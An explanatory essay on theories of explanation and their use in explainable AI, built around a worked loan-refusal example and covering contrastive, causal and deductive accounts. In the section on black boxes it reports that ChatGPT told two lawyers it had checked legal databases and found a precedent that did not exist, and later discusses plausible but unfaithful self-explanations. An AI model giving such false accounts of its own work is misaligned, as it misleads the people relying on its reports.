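# Human explanation and the explanation of machine-learning models: descriptions, reasons and justifications

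## What people mean by an explanation

An explanation is information that helps someone understand something. People ask for explanations of events, of each other's behaviour and of decisions that affect them. Philosophers, psychologists and linguists have long studied how people ask for explanations and what they accept as an answer. Computer scientists now work on a version of this problem in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. These models are programs that learn their rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer, and people want to know why a model produced a particular diagnosis, risk score or loan decision. Many XAI researchers base their work on human explanation because they think people will expect roughly the same things from a machine's explanation as from a person's.

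Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "explanation". *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four published definitions, which differ on whether an explanation has to make someone understand or only has to contribute to their understanding. The paper adopts the weaker version, in which an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to a certain kind of person's understanding of some matter, in a context and with a goal. The explainer gives the explanation and the explainee receives it. Under this definition, very different answers to the same question can count as explanations.

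### One refused loan

Take a lender who scores applicants with a formula:

score = 0.1 × income in thousands − 1.0 × missed payments + 0.2 × years in job

The lender grants the loan if the score is 4.0 or more. Ana has an income of 34 thousand, one missed payment and three years in her job. Her score is 3.4 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 3.0, so the lender refuses her. Real credit models use many more inputs and often combine them in ways that hardly anyone could follow. This model is simple so that readers can check any explanation of it by hand.

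When Ana asks why she was refused, the loan officer can describe how the score came about: her income added 3.4 points, her missed payment took off one, her time in the job added 0.6, and the total fell short of 4.0. A description explains how the output arose without claiming that it was right. The officer might instead give a reason, which is a consideration on which someone based an action or judgment. For example, the lender holds a missed payment against an applicant because someone who has missed one may miss another. Or the officer might give a justification, which is meant to show that the decision was right or permissible by some standard, whether or not that standard played any part in the decision. For example, the lender has lost money on most borrowers with scores like Ana's, and the law allows it to turn such people down.

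In everyday speech, all of these count as explanations. ICAR's *Explanation*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, lists more uses of the word, including requests for a definition, a story of what happened, or instructions. It also notes that "You owe me an explanation!" is a demand for a justification.

The answers can differ, and sometimes the difference matters a great deal. In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a thesis on explanatory dialogue, Berman (2026) imagines a man called Oliver who applies for sickness benefit. The agency turns him down, stating that his condition doesn't rule out other work. In fact the caseworker suspects him of faking his symptoms because he lives in a neighbourhood with repeated reports of welfare fraud. The stated ground might well justify the refusal, but it doesn't explain why the agency turned him down.

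A model's formula has no attitude towards applicants. If someone at the lender chose the figure of −1.0 because they distrust people who miss payments, the reason is that person's. But if an algorithm fitted the figure to past loans, perhaps nobody ever held that view. In that case, Ana can get a complete description of her refusal, but there is no reason behind it, in this sense, that the officer could report.

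Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum, here the refusal, and what someone offers to explain it the explanans. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Miller (2018), treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller takes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger the observation that a why-question contains a yes-or-no question. "Why did the lender refuse Ana?" contains "did the lender refuse Ana?" and presupposes that the answer is yes. That presupposition is the explanandum. Miller also cites Daniel Dennett, who says "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?" Physics alone explains why planets are round, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be. The description of Ana's score answers "how come?" and the lender's reason answers "what for?", but neither shows whether the refusal was right.

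People easily slip from explaining one thing to explaining another. Berman separates events and states in the world from beliefs, judgements and decisions. "Why do people who miss payments default on loans?" is a question about the world, while "Why did the lender judge Ana a bad risk?" is about a judgement. Anyone who explains a model's output is answering a question about a judgement, or something like one. The formula shows exactly how Ana got 3.0, but it is not evidence about whether people like her repay.

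### Explaining and arguing

Justifying a decision is close to arguing for it, and arguing has a different aim from explaining. According to Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, people argue to convince someone of an unsettled claim, and they explain to help someone understand. Logic textbooks distinguish the two by whether the statement being argued for or explained is in doubt. For example, someone who says that the Challenger shuttle exploded because a seal in a booster rocket failed is explaining, since everybody knows that the shuttle exploded and the speaker isn't trying to prove it.

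The two are hard to tell apart by wording. Both can contain "because", "since" and causal claims. Bex and Walton conclude that only the surrounding conversation can settle which one is meant, and sometimes even that is not enough. In their example, Allen wants the city to forbid the demolition of its old warehouses because they are architecturally valuable. Beth asks why they are so valuable. She may doubt that they are, or believe it and want to understand why. Allen replies that the older buildings give the town its character, which could answer her in either case.

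To keep software agents from confusing argument with explanation, Bex and Walton wrote rules for a dialogue that contains both. A participant may argue only for a statement that the other side has not yet accepted, and may ask for an explanation only of a statement that both sides accept. After an explanation, the listener reports whether they understand it, not whether it convinced them. When a "why?" could be a request for either an argument or an explanation, the other participant asks the speaker which they meant.

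The distinction also changes what counts as a mistake. A bank manager asks Mr Smith for a credit reference, and Smith names his friend Jones. When the manager asks how the bank can know that Jones is trustworthy, Smith vouches for him. This is worthless as an argument because it is circular, but a circular explanation can be perfectly good if the process it describes is circular too. Bex and Walton give the example of a diabetic whose weight raises his insulin, which makes him eat more, which raises his weight.

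Ana's "why?" is ambiguous, like Beth's. If she accepts that the lender refused her and wants to know how it happened, the arithmetic is enough. If she thinks she is a good risk and the lender has made a mistake, the arithmetic doesn't answer her question. A lender may find it convenient to misunderstand her. ICAR observes that explaining casts one party as the expert and the other as the ignorant layman, while arguing puts them on a more equal footing. Someone who is challenged can therefore try to gain an advantage by replying "Wait, let me explain!"

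### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. Philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on. Alvarez and Way, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), illustrate the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason to introduce it, and it may also be her reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, which motivates her but doesn't favour the tax.

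Shakespeare's Othello illustrates the need for a third category, the explanatory reason. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes, falsely, that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, while the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Because she has been faithful, there is no normative reason for the killing, whether or not infidelity could ever be one. Most if not all philosophers who write on the subject distinguish normative from motivating reasons. Fewer explicitly defend the threefold division, and others rely on it under different names.

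The same thing can happen to Ana. Suppose the missed payment on her file is a clerk's error. The lender's reason for refusing her was a missed payment that never happened. The lender refused her because the file recorded one. But nothing about her payment history favoured refusing her, and with the record corrected she would score 4.0 and get the loan. An officer who told her only "because of your missed payment" would have stated the lender's motivating reason accurately but left her with a false belief about why she has no loan.

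So a description of an output gives explanatory reasons, a report of what the lender held against her gives motivating reasons, and a justification gives normative reasons. The formula's coefficients resemble the weights of reasons, in that income counts for the loan and missed payments count against it. Reasons do seem to weigh against each other in this way. For example, the fact that a joke is funny favours telling it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone counts against telling it. The loan formula adds its terms and keeps its weights fixed because its designer built it that way, but some philosophers deny that reasons combine by simple addition or keep the same weight from one context to another.

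### Finding an explanation and giving one

Miller starts from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's remark that explanation is both a process and a product, and splits the process in two. The cognitive process is working out the causes of the explanandum and selecting some of them. Miller connects it with abduction, Charles Sanders Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make the fact unsurprising. The product of this process is the explanation. In the social process, the explainer passes knowledge to the explainee, usually until the explainee has enough to understand the causes.

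At the lender, the officer reads Ana's file and works out what lowered her score. The product is the statement "You missed a payment." The social process is the phone call in which Ana hears this, objects and asks again. An officer who identified the cause correctly can still fail to make Ana understand it during the call.

Miller uses the division to criticise his own field. In his terms, extracting a chain of causes from a model and displaying it is causal attribution, not explanation, though the viewer might build an explanation from it. He adds that attribution is in many cases the easiest part of the problem, because the causes inside a computer model are well understood and open to inspection. That is plainly true of Ana's formula, but much harder to accept for models whose workings nobody can follow.

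### Black boxes and models that explain themselves

People usually call such a model a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to understand and to proprietary functions. Ana's three-term formula would be a black box to her if the lender declined to publish it.

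This kind of complexity is relative to human patience. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) ties opacity to whether a person can follow the computational steps in a reasonable time. In principle, someone could follow them all. Berman illustrates the result with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, each a branching series of tests, trained on German credit data. A full account of one refusal begins with the fact that 88 of the 100 trees output "no". Tree 1 did so because the applicant has no checking account, wants a credit of 8,724 or less over more than 16 months, is 32 or younger, and meets about nine other conditions. The account then moves on to tree 2, and so on. All of it is true, but hardly anyone would understand the refusal better after reading it.

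In practice, organisations give people shorter explanations. In 2020, the Swedish public employment service introduced a neural network that predicts a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. According to Berman, the explanations that accompany its predictions list the factors that contributed most, such as length of unemployment and city of residence, but not how they contributed. One caseworker told interviewers that sometimes you can't understand "what tilts the scale". Staff at the agency wrote the template for these explanations and software fills it in, so none of the wording comes from the network itself. The explanations from rule-based expert systems of earlier decades, such as the medical program MYCIN, also reached the user through an interface that people had built.

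Large language models broke this pattern. Engineers train these models mainly to predict the next fragment of a text, and as a by-product the models will explain their own answers in fluent prose when asked. No designer has decided what these self-explanations may contain, and they need not be based on a separate record of how the model reached its answer. In 2023 two American lawyers who were suing an airline asked ChatGPT whether a precedent it had supplied was real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and found the case in legal research databases, but the case did not exist.

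### Faithful and plausible

The lawyers received an answer that sounded right but was false. XAI researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it is true of how the model produced its output. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and point out that an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, engineers can train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote and have it comment on another model's decisions. The comments will read well but may have no connection with what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a possible worst case in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

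Suppose the lender tells Ana that it refused her because her savings are too low. Many people would accept that explanation, but it is unfaithful because the formula has no term for savings. Ana could save for a year, apply again with everything else unchanged and score 3.0 again. Reading the formula out to her would be entirely faithful, but it might not persuade her of anything.

Usage has since changed slightly. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and understandable. Sun adds utility as a separate criterion, meaning whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do, and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation of a language model simplifies what happens inside it.

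Researchers disagree on whether explanations should aim for plausibility. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if the purpose is to get people to act in some positive way. Jacovi and Goldberg take nearly the opposite view in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which defines plausibility as persuasiveness regardless of whether the model was correct, and calls the pursuit of it an ethical issue. Berman thinks it depends on the stakes, so a language tutor's program may argue for an idiom as convincingly as it can, but a system that assists high-stakes decisions should give the actual basis of its output. Miller's allowance seems to depend on somebody already knowing that the output is right. If nobody does, a convincing explanation takes away the user's best chance of noticing an error. The worry is greater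 with language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes their self-explanations as plausible by default and suggests that training them on human feedback could work against faithfulness.

### The case for learning from people

Miller's review is the fullest statement of the view that XAI should build on what other disciplines know about explanation. He first circulated it in 2017, revised it in 2018 and published it in 2019. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, most of them on everyday explanations of particular events and not on scientific explanation, and drew out four findings that he believed most people in AI did not know:

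- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the other unsaid.
- Explanations are selected. From a very large number of causes people pick one or two, and cognitive biases influence which.
- Causes matter more than probabilities. A statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless a causal explanation of the generalisation comes with it.
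- Explanations are social. They belong to a conversation, and the explainer fits them to what they think the explainee believes.

Miller also criticized most XAI research for relying on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The people who understand a model best are bad judges of what a layperson can use, and Miller and his colleagues likened the situation to "the inmates running the asylum".

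The evidence for the charge was thin. It came from a small sample of XAI papers, which typically didn't cite or build on work from the social sciences. This doesn't show that the papers' explanations failed anyone, and Miller claimed only that neglecting the social sciences could lead to failure. His case also depends on an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Even if people do expect this, an explanation could meet that expectation without leaving them better informed about the model.

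Berman makes the same complaint in 2026 about systems that explain models in conversation. He finds that their designers still tend to rely on their own assumptions about what would be useful, so he collected and analysed explanations that people had given each other. But he does not want machines to imitate every human way of explaining, because people do not explain only to inform. For example, a doctor who recommends surgery on a strong hunch may cite studies to the patient instead, because a hunch seems unprofessional. A system that imitated this doctor would also cite studies that were not the basis for its recommendation.

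## Finding out which question is being asked

When Ana asks "why?", the loan officer has to work out what she wants to know before looking for an answer. Ana may be disputing the decision, and then she wants an argument for it. But even if she accepts the decision, she could mean quite different things by the question.

### How come, what for and what if

Dennett's "how come?" and "what for?" both fit Ana's question, but sometimes only one has an answer. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) imagines being asked why he got up at seven. He can answer that the milkman's clatter woke him, but if the person wants a motive, the answer is "No reason, really." Likewise, if an algorithm fitted the −1.0 in Ana's formula, only "how come?" has an answer.

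Miller instead sorts questions by the kind of reasoning an answer needs. He adapts this scheme from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation".

| Question | Reasoning needed | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Associative: infer what you didn't observe from what you did | The lender refused her, so her score was below 4.0 |
| How did it happen? | Interventionist: change something and see whether the event still happens | Delete the missed payment from her file and the model grants the loan |
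| Why did it happen? | Counterfactual: undo what actually happened and simulate an alternative | If she had paid on time, she would have got the loan |

"What if?" questions go in the second row. Miller considers why-questions the hardest, because they need all three kinds of reasoning. For Ana's formula, the last two rows require the same calculation, since nothing in the formula is random and the lender has all her inputs on file. They can require different calculations when the question is about more than the file. Suppose Ana missed the payment because she had just changed jobs. If she had stayed in the old job, she would have paid on time, but she would also have more years in the job. Two inputs to her score would then be different, so editing only the missed payment doesn't show what would have happened to her.

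### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen's theory starts from the idea that an explanation is an answer, so that a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He identifies a why-question by three things:

- The topic, P, is the statement that the question takes to be true, such as "the lender refused Ana".
- The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. It might be {refused, granted}, or it might be {refused Ana, refused Ben}.
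- The relevance relation, R, fixes what sort of thing would count as an answer, such as a preceding event, a motive or a function.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false and that A is true. The word "because" signals that A is relevant in the sense that R specifies.

The second and third parts can vary separately. Someone may ask what led Adam to eat the apple rather than the pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Someone else may ask what motive he had for eating it when he could have refused. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* points out that "because he was hungry" may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, but not why he chose it over other fruit. In these terms, "how come?" and "what for?" are why-questions with the same topic but different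 relevance relations.

In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question arises in a context only if the accepted background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out every possible answer. If the question doesn't arise, the right response is a correction. For example, if Ana asks why the lender marked her down for her savings, the officer should tell her that it didn't.

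A harder case involves paresis, a disease that strikes a small share of people with untreated syphilis. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) uses it to show that the sentence "Why did John get paresis?" can express a good question or a bad one. If the question is why John got it when his brothers didn't, the answer is that he had syphilis. But doctors can't explain why he got it when other people with syphilis didn't, so van Fraassen would reject that question. Credit scoring has the same problem. Some borrowers who score exactly 4.0 will repay and others will default, but we can't use the formula to explain why one defaulted and another didn't, because it gives them all the same score.

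Van Fraassen then judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. He illustrates the third test with Janet, whom a university turned down. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, so "because she is a woman" looks like an answer. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Once you know that Janet applied to history, her sex adds nothing to the explanation. Van Fraassen has no formula for combining the three tests, and he is less confident in this part of the theory than in the rest.

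### Whether anything can explain anything

Much depends on the relevance relation, R, but van Fraassen's formal definition doesn't restrict it. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher shows that this lets any true statement, A, explain any other, B. We can let the contrast class contain only B and its negation, and define R so that it holds only between A and the topic B with this contrast class. "Why B?" then has exactly one direct answer, "because A". Under this definition, the fact that Paris is the capital of France can explain why the lender refused Ana.

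Kitcher had made the objection earlier with Wesley Salmon. In their best-known example, which is less artificial, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on some other day of that year. If R is astral influence, a true description of the positions of the stars and planets counts as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon thought that, under any decent theory, people should reject this question.

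Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen's theory does tell them to. They build on a defence by Alan Richardson and quote van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are admissible, and the context selects among them. Astrology isn't accepted science, so the Kennedy question fails before anyone looks at an answer. Cani makes the same reply to the A-and-B construction.

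Kitcher and Salmon argued that van Fraassen's theory is trivial unless it limits what counts as relevant, but that objective limits would mean it no longer depends purely on context. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Salmon and Kitcher (1997) maintain that pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean, doesn't remove the traditional problems of explanation. One of these problems is that a calculation can be reversed when an explanation can't. Anyone who knows Ana's score, her missed payment and her years in the job can work out that she earns 34 thousand, but her score doesn't explain her income.

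Van Fraassen responds to this problem with a story about a tower whose owner built it so high because he had vowed that its shadow would cover a certain terrace every evening. In that context, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. Kitcher objects that the owner's intention explains the height, and that the shadow matters only because the owner had it in mind. Cani concedes that van Fraassen didn't solve the problem in its original form, but thinks he recast it successfully.

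The replies seem to rule out astrology. But they take the list of relevant factors from current science, and Kitcher's main point was that a theory of explanation should explain what makes a factor relevant. He still values the analysis of why-questions as an account of how people answer them in practice.

People who explain a model's output have an easier task than philosophers of science, because the program determines which factors were used. If Ana asks how her score came about, only the inputs and the steps in the calculation are relevant. If the model didn't use her savings, an explainer who blames them has switched, without saying so, to a looser standard of relevance, such as "anything a lender might hold against an applicant".

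### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton focused on the contrast between the event that happened, which he called the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind, which he called the foil. The bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly said that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than, for example, bakeries. In Kitcher's version, Sutton was answering a priest, who presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

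Lipton proposed a rule for answering such questions, the difference condition. Under this rule, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. The rule improves on an earlier one by David Lewis, who asked for an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q if Q had happened. Lewis's example was his own visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him, and that invitation presumably wouldn't have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, although it would no longer explain his choice. It would fail Lipton's test, because the Oxford invitation would be its counterpart in the history of his not going to Oxford.

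Dennis Temple did not accept that contrastive questions are special. He argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a longer statement. Lipton answered that people can often explain a contrast when they couldn't explain either half in full.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their features. Suppose all you know about one picture is that the animal has four wings. That is enough to explain why the program chose "bee" and not "fly", since flies have two wings. A full explanation of the label would also have to include the number of legs and the stinger. The contrastive explanation is shorter, and it deals with the part the questioner found puzzling.

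### One case or two

Miller's paper turns the difference condition into a definition that a computer can apply. He uses structural causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for working out each variable's value from others. Roughly, a value is a cause of an outcome if changing it alone would have prevented the outcome. If preventing the outcome requires changing several values together, those values are jointly a cause.

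He distinguishes two contrastive questions. "Why this rather than that?" compares what happened in one case with a foil that never happened, while "Why this here but that there?" compares what happened in two cases. The answer to either question is a pair of values of the same variable. One value helped cause the fact. The other would have helped cause the foil in some situation possible under the model or, if there are two cases, did help cause the second outcome. The answer leaves out anything the two sides share. For the bee and the fly, the pairs are a stinger versus no stinger and four wings versus two, and six legs are left out because both insects have them.

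Two other applicants show how much this matters for Ana.

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 34 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | Refused |
| Ben | 34 | 0 | 3 | 4.0 | Granted |
| Carla | 46 | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | Granted |

If Ana asks why the lender refused her but gave Ben a loan, the answer is her missed payment, since she and Ben have the same income and the same time in the job. If she asks why Carla got a loan and she didn't, the missed payment can't be the answer, because Carla has one too. The answer is that Ana's income is 12 thousand lower than Carla's, which lowers her score by 1.2 points. Both answers explain the same model's score of 3.0 for Ana, and they differ because the foil, the applicant she is compared with, has changed.

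The one-case question is "why did you refuse me rather than grant the loan?" Any one of three changes would have brought Ana to 4.0: no missed payment, an income of 44 thousand, or eight years in the job. All three inputs therefore count as causes, and the foil hasn't narrowed them down. The foil "rather than a fly" rules out most of what one might mention about Miller's program, because that program has several possible labels. The loan model has only two outputs, so "rather than grant the loan" adds nothing to "why did you refuse me?" Lipton noted that asking "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to asking for all the causes of P. The contrast needs a second case to be useful for yes-or-no decisions, which include many of the decisions that people most want explained.

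Comparing Ana with Carla also shows a weakness in the definition. Ana has three years in her job and Carla has two. With eight years Ana would have got the loan, so her three years count as a cause of the refusal. With one year Carla would have scored 3.8, so her two years count as a cause of the grant. Because the values differ, the definition returns "three years against two" as a second contrastive cause. But Ana's extra year earned her 0.2 points more than Carla, and simply printing the list of causes would seem to suggest that Ana had been in her job too long. Lipton's wording avoids this if the cause is read as "too few years in the job", since Carla has even fewer. Software that applies Miller's version would have to check whether each difference raised or lowered the score.

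The second case can also be the same person at another time. Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel distinguish contrasts between two objects from contrasts between two times. Ana might ask why the lender refused her this year after granting her the same loan last year. If her figures haven't changed and the lender has raised its cut-off from 3.0 to 4.0, the different outcome is due entirely to the change in the lender's rule. Miller's general definition covers this case because it includes differences between the two models' rules as well as between their inputs.

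Comparisons work best between similar cases. Lipton thought a contrastive question was sensible only if fact and foil have largely the same history, so that the differences stand out. Ana would learn little from being compared with an applicant who has an income of 90 thousand, no missed payments and twenty years in the job, because she differs from that applicant in everything.

### What people ask of AI systems

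Designers expected contrastive questions long before the current wave of XAI. Users of MYCIN could ask it "Why didn't you do X?" In 2009, Lim and Dey found that "why not?" questions were common for context-aware applications, which adapt to a user's situation. That same year, Haynes and colleagues found that users of a virtual aviation pilot particularly wanted information about contrast cases. In 2020, Vera Liao and colleagues published a bank of questions that users might ask about an AI system, drawn up with designers of AI products.

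Researchers have given two-case questions less attention. In a study by Wang and colleagues, some clinicians who used AI-driven diagnosis in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Miller counts this as a request for a two-case contrast, and when he wrote his paper he knew of no work in explainable AI on such questions.

Recent lists of questions go well beyond "why?" and "why not?" Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations are produced, adds "what if?", "how to?" and questions about a model's overall pattern. In Zhong's example, a refused loan applicant wants to know why the lender decided as it did, whether the decision was fair and what she could change to get a different one. A counterfactual explanation suits the last question but doesn't tell her whether the decision was fair. Zhong compiled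 the list by analysing concepts and methods, not by recording what users ask.

None of this shows that people ask contrastive questions as often as the theory implies. Miller even claims in his survey that people request only contrastive explanations. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but often ask plain ones out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world. These plain questions have no hidden foil, and answering them requires an unbroken chain of causes.

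The user studies found that "why not?" questions are common, which gives designers good reason to support them, but the studies don't show that every "why?" question contains one. That stronger claim is hard to test, because anyone who believes it can supply a foil for any question afterwards. A fairer test would ask people what they had expected before giving them the explanation, and count how many had nothing particular in mind. Someone who has just been refused a loan probably expected a different outcome, so the theory seems more likely to hold for Ana than for a curious bystander.

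### Answering a question nobody asked

An explainer who guesses the wrong foil can give an answer that is true and faithful but doesn't help the questioner. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, and the answer is "Because she was hot." This is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed. It doesn't help a questioner who wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is just as good a reason to do that.

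A simple check, then, is whether the proposed explanation holds equally well for the foil. If Ana has Carla in mind and the officer tells her "you missed a payment", the explanation fails this check because Carla missed one too. Ana will probably say so if she knows Carla's record. If she doesn't, she may leave satisfied, believing that the missed payment is the difference between them. So the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that the officer answered the right question.

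Software often gives a full explanation instead of guessing which question the user is asking. Miller found that most systems that took contrastive questions didn't give contrastive answers, because they never picked out the difference between fact and foil. If a system gives Ana a full account of her own score and another of Carla's, she has to work out the difference herself.

The foil may also be something the model could never have produced. In a dialogue Miller invented, a user asks the arthropod program why it didn't label a picture as an octopus, and it replies that it only classifies arthropods. Ana might similarly ask why the lender refused her instead of offering a smaller loan. No fact about Ana answers that, because the formula can't output an offer of a smaller loan. The officer should say so, and if Ana wants to know why the lender built the formula that way, she needs to ask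 whoever designed it.

The simplest way to find the foil is to ask for it. Where that isn't possible, Miller suggests inferring it from what would normally have happened, or even from where the person is looking. A lender that chooses the foil itself can make the refusal look like the result of Ana's own conduct by comparing her with Ben, or like a matter of money by comparing her with Carla. Both comparisons are accurate, so checking the explanation against the formula wouldn't show that the lender's choice of foil had shaped the explanation.

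## Describing how the model reached its output

Suppose Ana accepts that the lender refused her and only wants to know how its model reached the decision. The officer now has to describe what happened, but a description can be true without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species' appearance accurately without explaining why the bird looks that way. Philosophers of science have rival theories of what makes an explanation more than a description, and which XAI methods count as explanations depends on which theory you accept.

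### Deriving the output from a law

The modern debate started with Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. This explanation combines particular facts about the thermometer with general laws about how glass and mercury respond to heat, and together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

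Hempel and Oppenheim drew four conditions from such cases. The explaining statements must logically entail the description of what is being explained, include a general law that the derivation needs, be testable, and be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). On this account, explanation and prediction have the same form. Saying that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed is therefore an incomplete explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from those facts alone.

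Ana's refusal fits the pattern well. The formula and the cut-off of 4.0 serve as laws, and her income, missed payment and years in the job are the particular facts. Together they imply a score of 3.0 and a refusal. Anyone with her file could have predicted the result before she applied.

It's less clear that a lender's formula counts as a law. Hempel contrasted the law "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with the statement "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which may be true but doesn't explain why any particular member is bald. The formula is more like a law than the school board statement is, because it determines what anyone would score, including people who never apply, but the lender can replace it next month. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that a trained neural network is an instance of a law at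 all. They see more promise in symbolic regression, which searches for short equations that fit what a network has learned.

Even if we let the formula pass as a law, the account admits derivations that explain nothing. One is the reversed calculation, which gets Ana's income from her score:

(3.0 + 1.0 − 0.6) ÷ 0.1 = 34

This satisfies all four conditions. In the textbook version, one calculates a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun.

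The other failure is that a derivation can include irrelevant facts. If Ana applied on a Tuesday, we could replace the cut-off rule with "the lender refuses everyone who applies on a Tuesday and scores below 4.0". This rule is also true, and the derivation now depends on the fact that it was a Tuesday, although the day had nothing to do with the refusal. Wesley Salmon, who called irrelevancies "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations", gave the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant.

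Salmon first tried to fix this with statistics, proposing that a fact is explanatory only if it changes the probability of the outcome, given the other relevant facts. This rules out the Tuesday, because people with Ana's score have the same chance of refusal on any day. But statistics often can't show what causes what. Suppose a lender finds that missed payments, job loss and default go together. The figures could look the same whether job loss causes both missed payments and default, or missed payments cause job loss, which then causes default.

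### Following the computation

Salmon later proposed a causal-mechanical account, in which an explanation traces the causal processes and interactions that led to an event. A real causal process can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff. A moving shadow isn't a causal process in this sense, because a distortion made at one point doesn't last. On this account, the flagpole explains the shadow because the causal process runs from the pole to the shadow and not back.

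For a machine-learning model, the obvious counterpart is a complete record of the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this record the "straightforward explanation" and point out that every neural network has one for every input. The record is also a formal proof that the input yields the output. They don't think it is usually a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), assesses the record against a list of explanatory virtues and rates it as causal-mechanistic, consistent and falsifiable, but lacking general principles.

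Christopher Hitchcock's objection to Salmon raises a more serious problem. When a cue strikes a billiard ball, it transfers both momentum and a smudge of chalk. Both travel with the ball, so tracing the process doesn't reveal that only the momentum matters to what happens next. A record of the lender's software has the same defect. If the program reads the date of Ana's application, a Tuesday, and copies it into her letter, the record includes the date alongside her income without showing that the date was irrelevant to the decision.

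A record of a network's millions of multiplications also doesn't show which of them could have come out differently without changing the answer. Similarly, if someone could follow all 6 × 10²³ molecules in a container of gas, the record would not show that countless other paths would have produced the same pressure.

### Giving part of the causal history

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, requires much less. His example is a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each of these has its own causes, and the history goes back to events such as the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could convey all of this history, and Lewis says that to explain the crash is to provide some information about it.

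The information can be negative. If someone asks why a CIA man was present when His Excellency dropped dead, "just coincidence" explains his presence by ruling out a plot. Lewis even finds a little information in the joke about the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The doctor's answer rules out the possibility that opium is inert and merchants secretly slip their customers a real sleeping drug.

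By this standard, many modest XAI outputs are explanations. When the Swedish employment service tells a caseworker that length of unemployment contributed to a prediction, it names one cause of that prediction, even though the caseworker can't tell in which direction it influenced the prediction.

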